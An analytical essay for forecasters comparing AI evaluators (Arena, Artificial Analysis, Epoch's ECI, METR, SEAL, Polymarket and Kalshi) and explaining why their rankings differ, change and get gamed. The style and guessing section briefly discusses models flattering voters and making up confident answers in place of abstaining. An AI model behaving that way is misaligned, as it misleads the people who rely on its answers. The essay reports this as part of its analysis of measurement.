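Five models appear in the top 15 of both the text ranking and the Coding Index at the same effort setting. The rank correlation between their two orders is only 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Five is far too few for a reliable estimate, and looking only at the best models lowers the correlation. It would surely be much higher across all the models on Arena. Still, among the top models, text rank seems to be a poor guide to coding rank.

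One reason may be that ordinary chat is no longer hard for the best models. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on Arena in April, is one point behind Fable 5.2 in text. The median text task with Fable 5.2 costs $0.24, compared with $33.11 for a coding task that takes about an hour. If most chat questions are easy enough for both models, extra ability will rarely change the vote. This resembles saturation on a fixed benchmark, but it is less obvious because Arena's scores have no ceiling.

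### Different strengths

GPT-6.2 Astra's rankings are harder to explain. The model is second on the Intelligence Index and roughly tied for first on the ECI, but fifth in web development, sixth in coding and seventh on Arena's overall agent ranking.

GPT-6.2 Astra is strongest in areas that count for more on the other two scales than on Arena. According to Artificial Analysis, it ranks first on Terminal-Bench-Science and second to Fable 5.2 on CritPt, a physics test. Science makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index, while few people bring research-level physics problems to a chat site like Arena. On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra.

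Epoch found a similar pattern in the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Lee calculated separate ECI scores for each field, and GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, with 167, although its overall score was lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis has its own benchmark, GDPx, with 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. Several evaluators therefore agree that the Astra models are relatively weak at software engineering, and the models' rank depends a lot on how much weight software gets.

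This kind of pattern predates the current models. In 2025, Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between models, to Epoch's data. The strongest pattern was general capability, meaning that models which did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The next distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively bad at vision and mathematics.

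A more recent chart-reading test, listed on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, only partly fits this pattern. GPT-6 Astra scored 71% and Fable 5.1 only 46.2%, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3%. A company's models can have a typical profile that not every new release shares.

### Style and guessing

Arena corrects its text scores for length and formatting, but not for tone, humour or flattery. Users who don't know the answer to a question have little else to judge the responses by. This could explain some of the difference between Arena's rankings and those from tests with answer keys, though it is hard to say how much.

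Human raters do not always favour the same companies, even when both rankings cover visual, interactive work. In Artificial Analysis's ranking of interactive 3D experiences built by the models, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 1318 to 1271. But in Arena's web-development ranking, Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 58 points.

Confident guessing might also win votes on Arena, because a made-up answer can look as good as a true one, but the rankings of two leading models suggest it doesn't help much. In Artificial Analysis' October results for AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, against 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Yet Carbon is first on Arena's text ranking and Astra is outside the top 15. The two models differ in many other ways, so guessing could still have a small effect.

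Not guessing counts for 5% of the Intelligence Index, which gives Carbon about 4.5 points and Astra about 2. If Artificial Analysis doubled that weight and shrank the others in proportion, Carbon would overtake Astra, by about 61.5 to 60.9. These figures are approximate because the published totals are rounded. Someone who needs answers they can rely on without checking might reasonably prefer the heavier weight.

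### Effort settings, harnesses and versions

Effort makes a large difference on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the same model five scores:

| Effort | Intelligence Index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Medium (the default) | 52 | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |

At low effort, GPT-6 Astra would rank just behind Muse Wonder. A customer who keeps the default setting gets a model that scores 52, while the score usually quoted is 57.

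Effort seems to matter much less in chat. Arena's text ranking lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 twice each, once with high effort and once with no effort setting named. The high-effort version scores 7 points higher in both cases, which corresponds to winning about 51% of decisive votes against the other version. Effort can't explain Fable 5.2's low place in the text ranking, since Arena tested it at max effort.

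Harnesses can change a score even more. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar environments whose rules and goals they have to work out themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra at max effort in the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. That run used a lower effort setting and cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

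Which of the two scores is fairer depends on the question. A standard harness tests every model under the same conditions, but it can miss how well a model works with the software its developer built for it. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 in mini-SWE-agent and doesn't condense long transcripts, so its scores may understate how well some models perform in their developers' harnesses.

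Two evaluators can also run the same tasks and get results that are not comparable. Surge AI, a data company, created the GDP.pdf benchmark, and Artificial Analysis runs its 100 tasks differently. Surge sends the original PDF to the model's provider and has Gemini 3.5 Flash grade the answer, while Artificial Analysis sends extracted text and page images and uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Fable 5.1, and it warns against comparing such scores directly with Surge's.

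Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reported a 17.3-point gap between a developer's own score and Scale's on SWE-Bench Pro, the software-engineering test that Scale runs. It found a spread of only 5.2 points when one model ran in three different harnesses. These rough, second-hand figures suggest that the harness is not the only cause of such gaps. Epoch's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) identified both harnesses and API providers as major causes.

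Updates to an index can also change the order. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. It then updated the index, and by 9 September the two were tied (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

### Tuning models to win votes

The best-known case of gaming on Arena involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on Arena with a score of 1417, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis. The version Meta released came 32nd when Arena tested it, and in November 2026 it ranked 260th of 427 models. The case is also good evidence that style can strongly affect votes.

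Later that month, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of about two million Arena matches between January 2024 and April 2025. The matches covered 243 models from 42 providers. The paper made four main criticisms:

- Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and companies could choose which variant to publish.
- Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.
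- Training on Arena data could help a lot. In one experiment, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.
- Arena had stopped showing 205 of the models to users without announcing it.

Arena replied that the paper's simulations were flawed and many of its numbers wrong. It said it published only the score of the model a company released, so a company could not simply report its best test result. It also objected that the ArenaHard experiment used 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so it did not measure success with Arena's voters.

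Whether private testing distorts the ranking depends on how the variants differ. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with a margin of error of ±10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 10 points too high. On the November 2026 text ranking, 10 extra points would take Fable 5.2 from eighth place to a tie for third. But this advantage comes only from noise, so it disappears once new votes replace the old ones.

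If voters really do prefer some variants to others, a company that tests several can find one they like more, and that model will keep its higher score as new votes come in. Voters may prefer it for its better answers or just for its more pleasing manner. Arena is right that it measures a real preference, but smaller companies that can afford fewer tests are less likely to find such a model.

Arena's April 2026 rules mainly address the first problem. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if this turns out to be false. The Maverick submission would have broken this rule. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

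Companies may still test several variants in private. At least 20% of matches must be between public models, so up to 80% could involve an unreleased one. A company that tests more also gets more of Arena's conversation data. The rules make it harder to publish a misleading score, but companies that do extra testing keep most of the advantage it gives them.

### Leaked tests and private ones

Fixed tests have a similar weakness, because their questions can leak into training data (contamination). Arena is less exposed because its users keep writing new prompts, but a company can still train on the kinds of prompts they tend to write.

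OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, had lost its value as a benchmark, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch still includes it as one of many benchmarks in the ECI.

ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, is also in the ECI. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra might have seen the older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra's training data ends in April 2026, so it should not contain these newer flaws. Using tasks newer than the training data is a good solution, but someone has to keep writing new ones, and scores from different months may not be comparable.

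Evaluators can also keep their questions private. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave private tests more weight to prevent gaming and dropped GPQA Diamond, which was saturated. It uses a private set of 657 tasks for AutomationBench-AA and removed 600 published questions from AA-Omniscience. But HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf and both Terminal-Bench tests are public, and together make up 40% of the index.

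Private questions are much less likely to enter training data by accident, for example when a lab copies large parts of the web. They offer less protection against a lab that wants to cheat, because it receives the questions whenever its model is tested. A lab can also train on similar tasks without seeing the private ones. This may make the model better at the work, or only at the format of the test, and the score alone doesn't show which.

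Secrecy also has a drawback. Outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answer keys or impossible tasks, as they can with a public one, so they have to trust the evaluator.

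## What each evaluator offers a forecaster

A forecaster needs a score that means the same thing when a question closes as when it opened. The evaluators differ a lot in how well they provide such a score, and the best source depends on the question.

### How fast is capability growing?

The ECI is the best suited of the four evaluators' measures to comparisons across years. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

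Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, against a previous record of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A line through the record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 would reach about 168 by November. Fable 5.2 is roughly six points above that trend, or five months ahead at the old rate. Recent top scores have 90% intervals of about ±3 points, so measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that the score is just one data point.

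*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, tested how quickly this kind of index could detect an acceleration. The researchers simulated models whose capability began to grow twice as fast on a certain date, generated benchmark scores for them, and estimated their capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted two straight lines to the best models, letting the software choose the date where the slope changes. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steep compared with the first. With moderate noise in the scores, the method detected the acceleration within two to three months.

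The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the test never misses a real doubling, a positive result should raise that estimate to only about 40%. The paper recommends treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

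On real data, the method dated the change to April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's scale, a factor of 1.95, which is just under the paper's threshold of 2.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a different test in April. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later scores. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, namely the ECI, a mathematics index, and the time horizon of the evaluation group METR. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted these three best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and laboratories can train models directly on the tasks, so progress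 on other work may have been slower.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues forecast progress to October 2028 by extending the trend in the best models, 0.55 units a year. On the ECI scale, that is about 13 points a year, which implies a top score of about 167 in November 2026. The actual record was 174, higher than even the 170 or so implied by the upper end of their range for the slope. They also found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year. Two misses in the same direction are weak evidence, but they suggest allowing more room above the line than below it.

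A question about a future ECI score also needs a rule for revisions like GPT-6 Astra's three-point rise, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. In November, Epoch changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised how the new method handles perfect scores. No finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100% on the ECI's curve, so Epoch replaces perfect scores with slightly lower ones. The choice of replacement affects the results, and it will matter more as models get more perfect scores.

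Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on an Anthropic system card (the safety and capability report that comes with a model), Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Its scores are not comparable with Epoch's, and outsiders can't reproduce them. Anyone writing a forecasting question about "the ECI" should specify whether they mean Epoch's version or Anthropic's.

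Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. This is a problem for any claim about the speed of progress, because going from 130 to 140 on the ECI may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 160 to 170. A straight line on the ECI can still be a good way to predict the next ECI score, but it doesn't show that capability grows at a constant rate.

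A forecaster also can't tell from an ECI score what work a model can do. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index.

#### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is easier to interpret because its unit is time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This doesn't mean that the model worked for nearly five hours or could reliably replace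 a person for that long.

METR updated its results on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The ECI trend implies a similar rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track METR's horizons, with about 4.5 ECI points per doubling, so at 14 points a year the horizon would double every 3.8 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's results are among the ECI's inputs.

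*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says that the time horizon has become harder to measure. Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and for the longest new tasks METR relies on estimates of how long a person would need. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgement mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

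Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who applies the "one working week" figure to all office work will overestimate how soon models can do that work.

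### Which model is best this week, and what does it cost?

The Intelligence Index is a poor source for long trends because Artificial Analysis keeps changing it. The version history from Artificial Analysis lists nine versions between January and November 2026. None of the ten tests in version 4.0 is still in version 5.0.1 unchanged:

| Test in version 4.0 | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
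| IFBench | Removed in June |
| GPQA Diamond | Removed in September |
| GDPval-AA | New version in June, removed in October |
| AA-LCR | New version in September, removed in October |
| SciCode | Removed in October |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Replaced by τ³-Banking in June and AutomationBench-AA in September |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Replaced by Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June and 4.0 in September |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Replaced by HLE-Diamond in October |
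| CritPt | Replaced by the hard subset of CritPt v2 in October |
| AA-Omniscience | Updated to version 1.1 in October |

Small updates can also change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the language models that grade three of the tests. In September, it gave SciCode programs 300 seconds to run instead of 60, so it no longer failed correct programs for being slow.

Saturation and gaming are the main reasons for the larger changes. Both are good reasons, but the changes make the index worse for forecasting. The answer to a question like "Will any model score 75 by June 2027?" depends partly on how Artificial Analysis changes its tests, unless the wording specifies a version of the index and how the question resolves if the company retires that version.

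The index is much better for comparing models released around the same time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) quoted its score, cost and speed. The model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and it produced 275 million tokens over the nine tests, almost four times the median for competing models. These figures may matter more than its lead of a few points to someone forecasting how widely companies will use a model.

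Cost trends need the same care with versions, because harder tasks make a model look more expensive. Artificial Analysis also changed its cost calculation in June to account for the discount providers give on text they have already processed. On 3 November, it changed how it measures speed. Forecasters can follow prices better by tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

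The index can also show the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, as long as both scores come from the same version of the index. To express a gap in months, a forecaster needs a longer series such as the ECI. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first model to pass that score, in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, which would allow a lag of three to seven months. The same calculation works for open-weight models.

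### Who will lead next month?

On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough probability. Both run monthly markets on the best AI model and settle them by Arena's text ranking. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the results since August 2025. On Polymarket, Google won October 2026, after Anthropic had won every month from February to September. Traders exchanged about $4.2 million in the October market.

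The winning company rarely changes. Someone who always bet on the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026. Kalshi's contracts are harder to predict because each names a single model. In July, September and October 2026, every model on Kalshi's list lost.

The two markets' rules for December also differ in their details:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
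|---|---|---|
| A contract covers | One named model | Any eligible model from one company |
| Time of check on 31 December | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| First criterion | "Rank (UB)" | Rank |
| Tiebreakers, in order | Arena score, number of votes, earlier release | Arena score with its unrounded digits, alphabetical order of companies |

Ties in rank are common on Arena when models' margins of error overlap, so the score will often decide how a Polymarket market resolves, even when the difference is far too small to be statistically meaningful. If the scores are also equal, the market would resolve to Anthropic over Google because Anthropic comes first alphabetically.

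Both markets use the ranking without style control, but Arena's text page shows the style-controlled ranking by default, so a forecaster who looks only at the default view could be following the wrong ranking. In January 2026, parallel markets covered the two versions. Their rules, as copied in Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* and *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, differ mainly in that setting. Those rules compared scores directly and did not mention rank, so older results are not a perfect guide to the current markets.

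A model's listing date on Arena can matter as much as its quality. Arena added Google's Gemini 4 Argon to the text ranking on 30 September, but Anthropic still won September's market, and Google won October's. Arena's log doesn't include the time of day, so Argon may have been added after the market's check or may not yet have been ahead. Either way, a forecaster has to estimate both when a laboratory will release a model and how long Arena will take to collect enough votes. Some markets allow for this delay. One on xAI's next model accepts the first score that appears within seven days of the release, according to rules published by Polymarket Explorer.

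These markets are a poor measure of general progress. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking was Kalshi's winner every month from March to June 2026, while the ECI record rose from about 156 to 162.5. By the end of June, the top model on Arena was about 7.5 ECI points behind Claude Fable 5, or half a year of progress at the usual rate. Arena had added Fable 5 to its text ranking on 10 June, so its absence doesn't explain the result.

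Arena's scores have a similar limitation, because they are relative to the other models. If every model on the site improved equally, their expected win rates and the gaps between their ratings would stay the same. The gap between a new model and an old one that hasn't changed is more informative, although easy questions can keep it small.

Polymarket also has a market on the highest score itself, *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* In May 2026, traders gave a 32% chance to 1550, 18% to 1600 and 10% to 1700. The top score on 24 November was 1539, so 1550 was still plausible but the higher levels looked very unlikely. To score 1700, a model would have to win about 72% of decisive votes against the November leader. The 10% price for 1700 was probably too high even in May, though only about $5,000 had been traded on that contract.

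According to Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, the market resolves "yes" if any model reaches the level before the deadline. A new model's score can start too high while it has few votes and fall later, but that peak would still count. This makes "Will any model reach 1550?" somewhat more likely to resolve "yes" than "Will the leader be at 1550 on 31 December?"

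### Which narrow skill is improving?

For a question about one kind of work, such as drug discovery or finance, an overall index averages away most of the useful information. A SEAL leaderboard or another single benchmark is usually a better source if its tasks resemble that work.

Scores on a single benchmark tend to stay low while the tasks are too hard, rise quickly once models reach the right level, and flatten near the top. The ECI can help predict how long the rapid rise will last. At 14 ECI points a year, the best models would take about two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 11 months on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper curve. A straight-line forecast based on ARC-AGI's slow early progress would have been much too low.

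This method probably underestimates the pace of progress on new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. When almost all the scores are near zero, forecasters can't tell from them where the steep part of the curve begins.

Epoch AI also publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. These scores are a useful compromise between a single benchmark and the general index, but some may use only two benchmarks, so one unusual result can change them a lot.

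The main practical risk with SEAL is that a leaderboard may change or disappear before the question closes. For example, a question that depended on Scale's private SWE-Bench Pro ranking would have lost its source by October 2026. A good question therefore specifies the benchmark version, harness and effort setting, and how it will resolve if Scale stops updating the board or hasn't tested the best model by the closing date.
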